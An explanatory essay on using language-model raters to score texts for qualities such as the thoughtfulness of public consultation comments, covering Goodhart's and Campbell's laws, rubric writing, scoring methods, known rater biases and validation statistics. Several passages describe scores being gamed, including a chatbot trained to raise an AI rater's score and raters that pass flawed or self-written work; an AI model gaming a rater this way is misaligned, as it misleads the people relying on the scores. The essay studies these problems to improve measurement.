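# Using AI judgment to measure wellbeing, understanding, truthfulness and civic quality

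## Why some goods are hard to measure, and what an AI rater adds

Governments, companies and researchers care about wellbeing, understanding, truthfulness and the quality of public discussion, but have trouble measuring them. Since 2023, some have used language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read texts and score them for such qualities. For example, a city government might receive 4,000 comments in a month-long online consultation on closing a shopping street to cars. The council might then want to know whether the discussion was thoughtful, but the only figures it has are the numbers of comments, commenters and clicks on "agree".

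Those figures are accurate, but they aren't enough to answer the question. A month of insults would also produce many comments, and a comment that led forty people to reconsider would add only one to the total.

Thoughtfulness is hard to measure partly because nobody can observe it directly, as they can a click. Readers infer it from other things, such as whether a commenter gives a reason, answers the person above, or concedes that the shopkeepers will lose something. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) put ideology and democracy in the same class in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI. Social scientists have measured concepts like these for over fifty years, but they have had to do it indirectly, through things they could observe.

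The signs also change with the setting. "Have you ever pushed a pram down that road?" can be a taunt in one thread and a useful question in another. A measure that works in one context may fail in the next, so Wallach and colleagues want users to re-examine it each time they apply it in a new context.

People also disagree about what is being measured. One councillor calls a comment thoughtful if it weighs costs against benefits. Another would include a resident's furious account of a near miss at the crossing, which doesn't weigh either but tells the council something it did not know. More data will not settle this, since both councillors have read the same comments. Anyone who measures an abstract concept has to keep some of its meanings and drop others. Often that choice is part of the measuring procedure, where outsiders can hardly examine it.

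Social scientists use the term construct for a quality that a score should capture but nobody can observe directly, in this case thoughtfulness. They call a measurable stand-in for it, such as the comment count, a proxy. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how far a score reflects the construct it is named after. A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. Any two clerks who count the comments will get the same total, so the count is almost perfectly reliable, but it has very little validity as a measure of thoughtfulness.

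Anyone can check reliability by measuring again. Validity is harder to check because an abstract concept has no agreed list of true scores to compare with. Wallach and colleagues recommend gathering several kinds of evidence. These include checking whether the scores look reasonable to people who know the subject, agree with other measures of the same concept, and predict what they ought to predict. They also include looking at what happens when people use the scores.

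### What an AI rater changes

An AI rater is a language model used to score or compare texts. The technical literature often calls this "LLM-as-a-judge". The city would write a rubric that defines thoughtfulness and gives the criteria for each score, then send it to the model with a comment. The model would return a number, perhaps with a sentence of justification.

Coding texts against a written scheme is an old method, but until recently it needed trained people. At three minutes a comment, two coders would spend 400 hours between them on the 4,000 comments, and few councils would pay for that over one street. The cheaper alternative was software that counted words or was trained to imitate labels that people had first supplied in bulk. A language model can apply a definition written in ordinary sentences to every comment at low cost. If the second councillor wins the argument about the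 furious resident, someone can rewrite a paragraph of the rubric and have the model rate all the comments again.

This puts the disagreement about meaning into a document that residents can read and object to, which is a real improvement. But the model's scores may not follow the document. They may be higher for long or fluent comments even when the rubric says to ignore length and fluency. Because the scores are so easy to produce, the council may also start using them to rank comments or to decide how much to pay the company that runs the platform. Either use raises a problem much older than language models.

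### What happens to a measure once people rely on it

Charles Goodhart came across the problem as an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he and his colleagues estimated how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. The Bank used this as one reason to lift its direct controls on bank credit in 1971, because it implied that interest rates alone could control the quantity of money. Bank lending and the money stock then grew much faster than the estimates predicted. Critics blamed lax policy. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) attributes much of this growth to the rule change itself, which made banks compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

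Goodhart was intrigued by a pattern across countries. Equations of this kind misbehaved in most developed economies in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the monetary measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He made this the basis of what he calls a "jocular footnote". He wrote *Problems of Monetary Management* for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Bank lists it as the paper where Goodhart's law first appeared. The economists Takeda and Ueda quote the 1975 wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is looser, because Goodhart was writing about a correlation that held while people only observed it and failed when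 they tried to use it for control.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how to evaluate government programmes, reached a harsher conclusion at about the same time. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a first version of which he gave at a conference in Hungary in 1974, argues that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law does not include the second claim, that using an indicator can damage what it measures.

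Campbell's clearest case comes from schooling. In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil gained on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that such tests might well be good indicators under ordinary teaching, so the problem was using them to set pay. In another of his cases, police forces were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

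Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", and he named exceptions to his law. The census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune, and he wanted researchers to find out why. He thought people in Chicago were right to trust the census over the vote count, even though voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator caught the contractors. With these exceptions, Campbell's law describes a pressure to corrupt measures that rises with the stakes and that outsiders can sometimes resist.

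Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies this worry to machine learning. We can easily measure whether someone has been persuaded, feels less uncertain or reports being more satisfied with life. It is harder to measure whether they have been helped to work out what is true, have gained knowledge or are living well. Trial and error works for the easily measured goals because the results show up quickly. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. No amount of such testing will show Bob whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Judging that requires someone to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

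Institutions already tend to pursue what they can count. According to Christiano, machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for any goal with a quick, measurable result. For a while, people notice when a proxy diverges from the good it stands for, and they correct the proxy. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave those to trial and error as well, which again requires something easy to measure.

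Christiano's argument has no experiment behind it, and its last step is the weakest. People have lived with bad targets for a long time, and in Campbell's Texarkana case somebody did notice the problem. Christiano's argument depends on a forecast that systems will become too complex for anyone to notice. It also assumes that hard-to-measure goals will stay hard to measure, which AI raters put in doubt.

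*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines a related idea, the "measurability gap", as the share of tasks that AI agents can do for less than a human wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. This differs from the gap between how thoughtful a discussion is and what a count of clicks measures.

### The parts of a score

To see what goes wrong when a score comes under pressure, it helps to take the score apart:

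score = quality + score bias + noise

The score is meant to measure quality, which is the construct. Score bias is the part of the score that comes from features other than quality, such as length or fluency. Noise is the part that changes when the rater scores the same text again. Averaging several ratings of a text reduces the noise but not the bias, because features like length are the same each time.

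Now suppose there is no noise, and that quality varies across the city's comments with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The rater in effect adds a bonus for length, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This bonus is independent of quality, so long comments are on average no better than short ones. The variances of independent parts add up, so the score has a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The correlation between score and quality is then 1 divided by 1.12, or about 0.89, which makes the score a very good measure by the standards of social research.

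A council that wants to act on the scores needs a second figure. If one comment scores a point higher than another, how much of that point is quality? On average it is quality's share of the variance, 1 divided by 1.25, or 80%. (The figure is exact if quality and bias both follow a normal distribution, and otherwise it is the best straight-line estimate.)

Then writers learn that longer comments score higher, or a developer trains a chatbot to raise the score, and the standard deviation of the bonus grows to 2. The spread of quality stays the same, but the variance of the score is now 1 + 4 = 5, its correlation with quality drops to 0.45, and only 20% of a score advantage reflects higher quality. When the council picks out comments that score two points above the average, their quality is now 0.4 points above average, down from 1.6.

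For any bias with standard deviation b, the correlation is 1/√(1 + b²) and the real share is the square of that.

| Standard deviation of the bias | Correlation of score with quality | Real share of a score advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 20% |

Reliability is perfect in every row because there is no noise. A second run of the rater reproduces every score, whether the bias is 0.5 or 2, so a council that tested its rater by running it twice would not detect the bias.

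The example is milder than reality in one respect, because it keeps bias and quality independent throughout. In practice, comments that give reasons tend to be longer, so length is at first a weak but real sign of thought. If length and quality correlate at 0.5, the score's initial correlation with quality is 0.94 instead of 0.89. Padding destroys the link between length and quality, which is closest to Goodhart's original description of a regularity that held until somebody used it.

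Bias can also shift for everybody at once. Suppose that next year every resident drafts with a chatbot, and each comment gains one point for fluency. The average score rises by a point even though the comments are no more thoughtful, while the correlation among that year's comments does not change. A check within a single year would miss the shift, and the council would probably mistakenly report that its consultations were improving.

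### Two answers

One answer to Goodhart, Campbell and Christiano is that AI raters narrow the gap between the number and the good it is meant to measure. The old indicators were crude because detailed ones cost too much. An AI rater can read the whole comment and apply a public definition. Anyone can raise a word count by padding a comment, but a writer may have to give reasons to score well on a rubric about reasons. The bias would then start small, and the city could change the rubric the same afternoon someone found a way to game it. Catalini and colleagues make the point more generally, describing AI as "an engine for expanding measurement itself".

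The other answer is that an AI rater supplies one more proxy, which is easier to mistake for what we want to measure because it is better than clicks. Christiano's hard goals would only appear to become easy. People could use trial and error, in writing or in training a model, to raise a score for "thoughtful" that did not exist before and is cheap and instant enough to check thousands of times. Catalini and colleagues also support this view. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because different systems tend to share blind spots. If one model overrates fluent prose, a second model used to check it may well do the same.

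Before anyone has adjusted to the rater, the two answers hardly differ, and even a fairly biased score could beat a count of clicks. They differ on how fast the bias then grows, whether anyone notices, and whether a new rubric reduces it. The arithmetic doesn't settle these questions, and the outcome may well vary from one good to another. For example, anyone can look up the bus timetable to see that a commenter got it wrong, but no such reference exists for whether her life is going well.

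## Defining the good and choosing how to score it

Before a council can score 4,000 comments for thoughtfulness, someone has to decide what the score measures, write the rubric and choose how the model will turn each comment into a number. Then they need to test the scores for known biases of AI raters.

### The text or the person behind it

A reader can judge whether a comment is respectful from the comment itself, or perhaps the thread above it, and two readers who disagree can point to the same sentence. Whether a resident is satisfied with her life is a question about the person, and her comment is only evidence. She may have written about nothing but parking, or she may only write when something annoys her, so a rater that reads her comment perfectly can still be wrong about her.

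One advantage of scores for people is that we can often check them against evidence outside the text. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) had a GPT model search the web and write a report on consumer spending in each US county. The model then rated the reports for how willing residents were to borrow money. The ratings tracked county credit scores published after the training data ended, which is decent evidence that the reports contained information about the residents. But this result is for whole counties, where individual differences average out, and credit scores reflect how people handle debt more than how they feel about it.

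It is easy to mistake a comment's score for a measure of the person who wrote it. Someone who has worried about the street for a month may write only "Please don't, my mother can't walk that far", and get a low score for reasoning. The council therefore can't conclude from low scores that residents did not think carefully.

### Writing the rubric

Political scientists call their rubrics codebooks. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) suggests a format that both people and models can use. Each category gets a label, a one-sentence definition, a clarification of what else counts, a "negative clarification" of what does not, and examples of both. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent. The negative clarification excludes students fighting the police, which belongs under "violent political demonstration".

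Seemingly minor exclusions like this change the results. One American project that counts protests includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while another widely used coding scheme leaves them out. Someone who asks a model to count protests without saying which definition to use may get a number that fits neither.

The council's rubric might define a thoughtful comment as one that gives a reason or a fact bearing on the decision. It could add that personal experience counts, even when the writer is furious, and that length, spelling and agreement with the council should not count. The council could start from the coding schemes political scientists already have for debate.

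Halterman and Keith tested whether two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, follow the rubric they receive, using codebooks on American protests, Pakistani violence and party manifestos. In one test they added a note that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and put a sentence about elephants into some documents. A model passes only if it drops the category when both the note and the elephant sentence are present, and keeps it otherwise. In another test they shuffled the labels, so that a word like "riot" might be paired with the definition of something else. Both models did badly on the elephant test, and did worse with shuffled labels than with the original ones because they were partly responding to the familiar word instead of the definition.

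Some individual errors look the same. Mistral-7B labelled a sentence about more money for education as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. In one comparison, the model did better with the label alone than with the label and its definition.

Suppose the second councillor wins the argument and the council's rubric counts the furious account of a near miss as thoughtful. A rater that falls back on the everyday meaning of "thoughtful" will still mark the comment down. The scores would then reflect the first councillor's view, and nobody reading the rubric would know.

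These tests used small models from 2024 that fit on a consumer graphics card, and Halterman and Keith expected newer models to beat their results. On the Pakistani data, training Mistral-7B on human-coded examples raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.53 to 0.82.

Asirvatham and colleagues found that GPT models followed definitions much better. They generated 3,000 tweets in favour of the environment, split equally between clean energy, plants and landscapes, and animals. Without a definition of the attribute "pro environment", the clean-energy tweets scored 93 on average, the plant and landscape tweets 50, and the animal tweets 85. With a definition that limited the attribute to clean energy, the averages were 93, 5 and 6.

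That result is impressive, but the test was easier than one with shuffled labels, because the definition narrowed a familiar concept without contradicting it and each tweet was a clear case. The same researchers also wrote 100 differently worded definitions for each of ten attributes, such as patriotic rhetoric, and used them to rate 300 passages from State of the Union speeches. The ratings correlated with those from the bare label at 0.64 for anger towards the other party and between 0.81 and 0.99 for the other attributes. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that wording hardly matters. The high correlations also mean that most of these definitions added little to the model's existing interpretation of the label. Someone whose concept differs from the everyday one should probably state the difference explicitly, then check the ratings of comments that the two meanings would score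 differently.

Different wordings of the rest of the prompt gave similar results. Ratings from 100 versions, including one in mock-Elizabethan English, had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 with ratings from the standard prompt. In other research, however, changing the prompt or model has reversed a finding.

A rubric can also fail by leaving something out. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) separates errors in applying a definition from errors in the definition itself. If the council's rubric doesn't mention questions, even an expert who follows it exactly will misjudge "Have you asked the bus company?". A model that applied the rubric more accurately would repeat the mistake more consistently. Statistical correction doesn't remove the mistake either, because it relies on human labels based on the same incomplete rubric.

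### From a text to a number

In pointwise scoring, the council sends the model the rubric and one comment, and asks for a number from 1 to 9. This takes one request per comment and gives a score that anyone can read, but the scores tend to cluster on a few values, which survey researchers call heaping.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares ways around this on three sets of texts: survey answers that might express fear of immigration, campaign advertisements of varying negativity, and statements in congressional hearings that might be grandstanding. It compares scores from five open-weight models with scores derived from people's choices between pairs of texts. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often favour multiples of 5 or 10, possibly because round numbers are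 common in their training data. Scores don't always cluster this way, though. Of the 25 sample ratings that Asirvatham and colleagues print from their own 0–100 scale, 18 are not multiples of five.

Probability-weighted scoring recovers some of the lost detail. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and ordinary scoring keeps only the most likely number. The weighted version averages over all the numbers on the scale:

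score = sum of (number × its probability) ÷ total probability of all the numbers on the scale

Suppose the model gives one comment a 60% chance of a 6, 30% of a 7 and 10% of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 6, 30% of a 5 and 10% of a 4. Ordinary scoring gives both a 6, but weighting each score by its probability gives 6.5 for the first and 5.5 for the second.

Weighting scores by probability only works if the model spreads its probability across several scores. Llama-3.3-70B put so much on its first choice that weighting hardly changed anything, and its scores for the advertisements stayed bunched near the ends of the scale. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which commercial services restrict. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface left out at least one of the nine probabilities for more than 90% of texts. They also avoided asking models to reason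 before scoring, because earlier work had found that this can distort the probabilities.

### Scores from pairwise choices

Pairwise comparison asks a simpler question: which of these two comments is more thoughtful? The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns many such choices into scores. It gives every comment i a score z_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = exp(z_i) ÷ (exp(z_i) + exp(z_j))

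Two comments with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring comment wins, so a comment that beats another three times as often as it loses to it scores ln 3, or about 1.10, higher.

The rater compares four comments from the consultation in pairs. Comment A proposes a three-month trial and says who would be worse off. B describes the near miss at the crossing, C says that the shops need parking, and D is a long comment calling the councillors idiots. The rater compares A with B twelve times, six times in each order, and chooses A nine times. It chooses B over C in eight of twelve comparisons, and C over D in nine of twelve.

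The odds are therefore 3 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C and 3 to 1 for C over D. If D's score is 0, C's is ln 3 = 1.10, B's is 1.10 + ln 2 = 1.79, and A's is 1.79 + ln 3 = 2.89. The rater never compared A with D, but the formula predicts that A would win 95% of the time, or about 11.4 times in 12.

Suppose the council runs that comparison and A wins only nine. No set of four scores can then match all four results exactly. The usual solution is to pick the scores that make the 48 observed choices most likely. A computer finds these scores by trial and adjustment.

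| Comment | Score from three pairs | Score after adding A against D |
|---|---|---|
| A (proposes a trial) | 2.89 | 1.65 |
| B (near miss) | 1.79 | 0.98 |
| C (parking) | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| D (insult) | 0 | 0 |

The order stays the same but all the gaps shrink, because D's three surprising wins make the rater's other choices look less decisive too.

Setting D to 0 was arbitrary, and adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions. Pairwise scores therefore show only which comments are more thoughtful than others, not whether the consultation as a whole was thoughtful, which is what the council originally asked. Even if every comment were better next year, the scores could be the same. To compare years, the council would have to include some of this year's comments in next year's comparisons and keep their scores fixed.

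Another drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of requests it takes. Four thousand comments make about eight million pairs. Even comparing each comment with around twenty others would take 40,000 requests, ten times as many as pointwise scoring.

Licht and colleagues found that pairwise choices gave better measurements than plain pointwise scores. Once they weighted the pointwise scores by probability and added five scored examples to the prompt, pointwise scoring matched or beat pairwise choices in all three sets of texts. The best rank correlations with the human scores were 0.92 for advertisements, 0.87 for fear of immigration and 0.66 for grandstanding. Comparing pairs usually helps people because they find it hard to use a scale consistently, but it did not help the models in the same way.

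However, rank correlation can hide heaping. On the advertisements, with no examples in the prompt, weighted scores from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B had similar rank correlations with the human scores (0.89 and 0.91), but Llama's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. Pairwise comparison cut Llama's error to 0.19, although its rank correlation fell to 0.83. Heaped scores could be enough for a council that only wants the fifty best comments, but not for one that wants to know how much better one thread was than another.

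A much smaller model can do the scoring if it is trained on enough human-labelled pairs. DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 pairs from each set, reached rank correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, and it needs no pairs once it is in use. All these comparisons are limited to English texts about American politics.

### Checklists

A checklist breaks the rubric into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the commenter gives a reason, adds a fact, or says who would lose. The rater answers each question separately, and the score is the number of yeses or a weighted total. Residents can see which questions got a no, which is harder to tell from a single score such as 6 out of 9.

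But three questions allow only four possible scores, so the scores will heap. Someone also has to decide how much each question counts. The account of the near miss earns a yes only for adding a fact, so it gets 1 out of 3 unless the council gives facts more weight. Checklists have become popular for evaluating AI systems, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) show in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that splitting a judgment into small factual questions does not make the rater impartial.

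### Known biases and how large they are

Researchers can find a bias in a score by changing one feature of a text, keeping its quality the same, and checking whether the score changes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs of chatbot answers that should tie. In some pairs, one answer is a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In others, both answers have the same content, but one is formatted with markdown (the code behind headings, bullet points and bold type). The bias is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the longer or more formatted answer, minus the share in which it picks the other one.

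| AI rater | Bias towards length | Bias towards formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

People may find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four raters 73% to 97%.

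These figures come from one independent researcher, small sets of pairs, and models that are no longer the newest, so the sizes of the biases may not carry over to another rater. One passage in the paper also still describes all five models as preferring shorter answers, which contradicts its own results. Even so, the differences between models mean that the council can't look up a single length bias for AI raters and subtract it.

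Fluency is likely to matter more than formatting for residents' comments, and the same kind of test would work for it. The council could have someone rewrite fifty clumsy comments in smooth English, without adding any content, and see how much their scores rise.

Order bias, the tendency to prefer a text because it comes first or second, was at most 0.04 for all five raters. Soumik concludes that it is now negligible, but that may be too optimistic because the test used two identical answers, which a rater can easily call a tie. Order could matter more when the texts differ and the choice is close. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of raters that handle images as well as text, found that some still change their choice when the order changes, and that length affects them even more. Halterman and Keith saw a related effect when they reordered the categories in codebooks, which led all four of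 their models to classify some documents differently.

The standard remedy is to ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to record a tie if the answers conflict. Soumik combined this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on a standard set of chatbot answers by 11.5 percentage points. Even the best combination in the study matched human preferences only 71% of the time.

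### Does a model prefer its own writing?

If residents draft their comments with a chatbot, and the council rates them with a model from the same company, the model might favour those comments. Many studies report this self-preference, but it is hard to measure, because a model that scores its own answer higher may be right that the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent judgment of quality from the score a model gives its own work.

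Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is not enough. Models often choose their own wrong answers on questions that are too hard for them, but they might choose any model's wrong answer on those questions. So the researchers replaced the rater's own bad answer with an equally bad one from a different model and counted only the difference as self-preference. In one set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39% chance of winning, but only 7 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 44% and 23 points. In reruns of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

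The remaining self-preference is still large enough to matter in some settings. Pombal and colleagues used checklists whose answers a program could verify. When a text failed a criterion, some raters were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using several raters reduced the effect but did not remove it.

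*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside models rank the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers more favourably than outside models did, and seven still did so without the rubric. They favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. Showing the raters which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding names is unlikely to help much.

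"Preference" may be the wrong word for some of this. A model that wrongly believes two drugs are safe together will make that error in its answer and then approve it as a rater. Whether the cause is preference or a shared mistake, the council should use a rater from a different model family than the chatbots residents are likely to use, and test whether chatbot-drafted comments still get higher scores.

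### A large test of GPT as a rater

The broadest evidence for AI raters comes from Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, who built OpenAI's *GABRIEL*, a free software package that sends texts to a GPT model with a standard prompt. It can rate each text from 0 to 100 or rank texts by comparing them in pairs. Asirvatham works at OpenAI, Mokski did the research while working there, and Shleifer is an economist at Harvard. OpenAI also funded the work, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed.

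To avoid hand-picking flattering examples, the researchers started with about 317,000 text datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share data and models. They filtered these down to 338 usable datasets with human labels, which supplied over 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an article is about sport or a speech is against immigration. Each task had up to 200 texts. The best models agreed with the human labels 85% of the time on the median task, and between 70% and nearly 95% on the middle half of tasks. Accuracy was no worse on datasets published after a model's training data ended, which suggests the models had not simply memorised the labels.

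Agreement on the weakest tenth of tasks was about 50% or lower, and 50% is what a coin flip would achieve on a yes-or-no question with an even split. The council therefore can't tell from the good average whether its own question is one of the bad ones. Most of the tasks also involved choosing a category, and the researchers had far fewer datasets with scores on a scale.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-5 differs from people more than people differ from each other. For each of 23 variables, they measured how closely each human rater agreed with the average of the others, and how closely GPT-5 agreed with the human average. GPT-5 agreed more closely than the typical human rater on 13 variables, less closely on 3, and about as closely on 7.

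This is limited evidence that GPT reads as well as people do, because only two of the variables, the formality and politeness of short texts, involved reading. Another 21 are ratings of countries' political institutions in particular years, for which the model had no text and relied on what it had learned in training. GPT-5 beat the typical human on politeness and lost on formality. Its correlation with the human average was 0.78 for formality and 0.55 for politeness, so it shared only about 30% of the variation in politeness. It could still beat individual raters on politeness because they agreed with one another so little. Matching one person is also a lower standard than matching the average of a panel, in which individual quirks partly cancel out.

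The paper's most useful idea is a test of whether a score responds to the right part of a text. A rater might call a left-wing speech "pro environment" just because left-wing politicians usually are. For the test, GPT wrote 1,000 campaign speeches for Labour politicians without any environmental content, and 1,000 pro-environment paragraphs to add to them. Removing the paragraphs lowered the average "pro environment" score from 93.5 to 2.2, but lowered the "left wing" score only from 97 to 94.

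They repeated the test on real material, using reports on how each US county regulates local business. After GPT had cut out the environmental passages, the ratings for strict environmental regulation fell by 81%, and those for high business taxes by less than 10%. Part of the remainder came from passages that the cutting had missed. The researchers corrected for these with a simple formula:

corrected rating = original rating − rating after cutting + allowance for missed passages

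To set the allowance, they rated how much environmental content remained in each report and used regression to estimate how much that content raised the score. The corrected ratings were close to the originals, which suggests that the model was mostly rating what the reports said about the environment.

The test is harder to apply to thoughtfulness, which is rarely confined to a separate paragraph. The council could try replacing the reasons in a comment with filler of the same length and tone. If the score hardly falls, it was probably measuring length or tone. The test can even be misleading for scores about people. A rater has to judge a resident's wellbeing from indirect clues, so a score that barely changes after someone removes every explicit mention of happiness might still be valid.

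The researchers estimate that rating 100,000 full-length sermons on ten attributes would cost $43 with the cheapest GPT-5 model and $1,083 with the most expensive. Paying people $15 an hour to read them would cost about $700,000. Even if each of the council's comments were as long as a sermon, the most expensive model would rate all 4,000 for about $43. These estimates leave out the work of writing the rubric and testing for bias. At the three minutes a comment assumed earlier, two people each coding 200 comments for comparison would need a total of 20 hours. At the same wage, that would cost $300, about seven times as much as the AI ratings.

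## Checking scores against human ratings

Once the council has scores for all 4,000 comments, the obvious way to test them is to have people rate some of the same comments and compare. For now, we assume that careful human ratings are correct, although people also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

The comments that both the AI rater and people have rated form a validation sample. *Measurement in the Age of AI* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) defines this as the observations for which researchers have both a cheap, scalable measure and a more expensive one that follows an explicit criterion. Here the more expensive measure is the ratings from two people who read each comment and apply the rubric.

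The council can number the comments and have a computer pick 400 at random. At three minutes a comment, two people would each need 20 hours to read them all. They should not see the AI scores, which could influence their own. The sample should be random because the council wants to use it to judge the scores on the 3,600 comments nobody will check. The first 400 to arrive may come from unusually keen residents, and the 400 that drew complaints are probably the ones the AI got most wrong.

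A random sample can contain very few bad comments, which makes it hard to tell how the AI rater handles them. Oversampling the comments it marked low can solve this. If it marked 200 low, people could rate all of those and a random 200 of the other 3,800. Any average over the full set then has to weight each comment from the second group 19 times as heavily as one from the first, because people rated only one in 19 of that group.

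### What the usual statistics miss

Suppose the council first asks a yes-or-no question, whether each comment is constructive, and gets these results from a simple random sample of 400:

| | Rater says constructive | Rater says not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say constructive | 350 | 10 | 360 |
| People say not | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The rater agrees with people on 360 of the 400 comments, or 90%, but a program that called every comment constructive would also reach 90%.

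Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the agreement with what two raters would reach by chance if each kept its overall proportion of yeses but handed them out at random:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The rater's answer is yes in 95% of cases, and people's answer is yes in 90%. By chance, both answers would be yes in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases and no in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so chance agreement is 86%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.29. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

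Kappa values are hard to compare across sets of texts because they depend on how common each label is. A rater that correctly labels 90% of constructive comments and 90% of the others has a kappa of 0.80 if half the comments are constructive, but only 0.43 if 95% are. Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake the rater makes.

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Say people give five comments 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the rater gives them 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the rater's scores rise in a straight line with the human ones. The mean error is 0, because the errors cancel out. But the rater scores the worst comment 1.5 points too high and the best one 1.5 points too low. This is scale compression, where scores vary less than the thing they measure. Like heaping, compression matters when the council wants to know how much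 better one discussion is than another.

The mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, is 0.8 here, so it does show a problem. But it would be the same for a rater that scored every comment 0.8 too high, and the council could correct that rater's scores by subtracting 0.8. It is better to report the correlation and both kinds of mean error, and to plot the rater's scores against the human ones.

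### Separate error rates for good and bad cases

The yes-or-no results look different when the council separates constructive comments from the rest. Sensitivity is the share of constructive comments the rater recognizes, here 350 of 360, or 97%. Specificity is the share of the other comments it correctly rejects, here 10 of 40, or 25%. So the rater misses three quarters of the comments the council would most want to find.

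Real raters can be this lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece was valid. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the raters correctly judged over 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which the researchers call agreeableness bias.

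The problem was hard to see in the overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such data, a rater with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a rater that approved everything.

Adding more raters still left most of the invalid feedback undetected. A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19% of it. A rule that rejected feedback if at least four models rated it invalid caught 31%, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5%, the most of any model, but it also wrongly rejected 16% of the valid feedback. These figures come from one task and from models that newer ones have replaced, so they may not apply to residents' comments, but the bias is possible and the council should measure it.

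A model can also have high overall accuracy but miss most of the cases it is meant to find. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills in the US Congress had passed the House of Representatives. It classified 91% of the bills correctly but identified only 20% of those that passed. When the researchers told it to ignore anything that happened after a bill's introduction, its accuracy fell to 64%, but it identified 69% of the bills that passed. Someone looking only at accuracy would pick the first prompt, even if they wanted to find bills likely to pass.

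### How small errors can change a finding

Councils and researchers usually use the scores to answer a further question, such as whether people in one neighbourhood wrote more thoughtful comments than people in another. Ludwig and colleagues focus mainly on this use of the scores.

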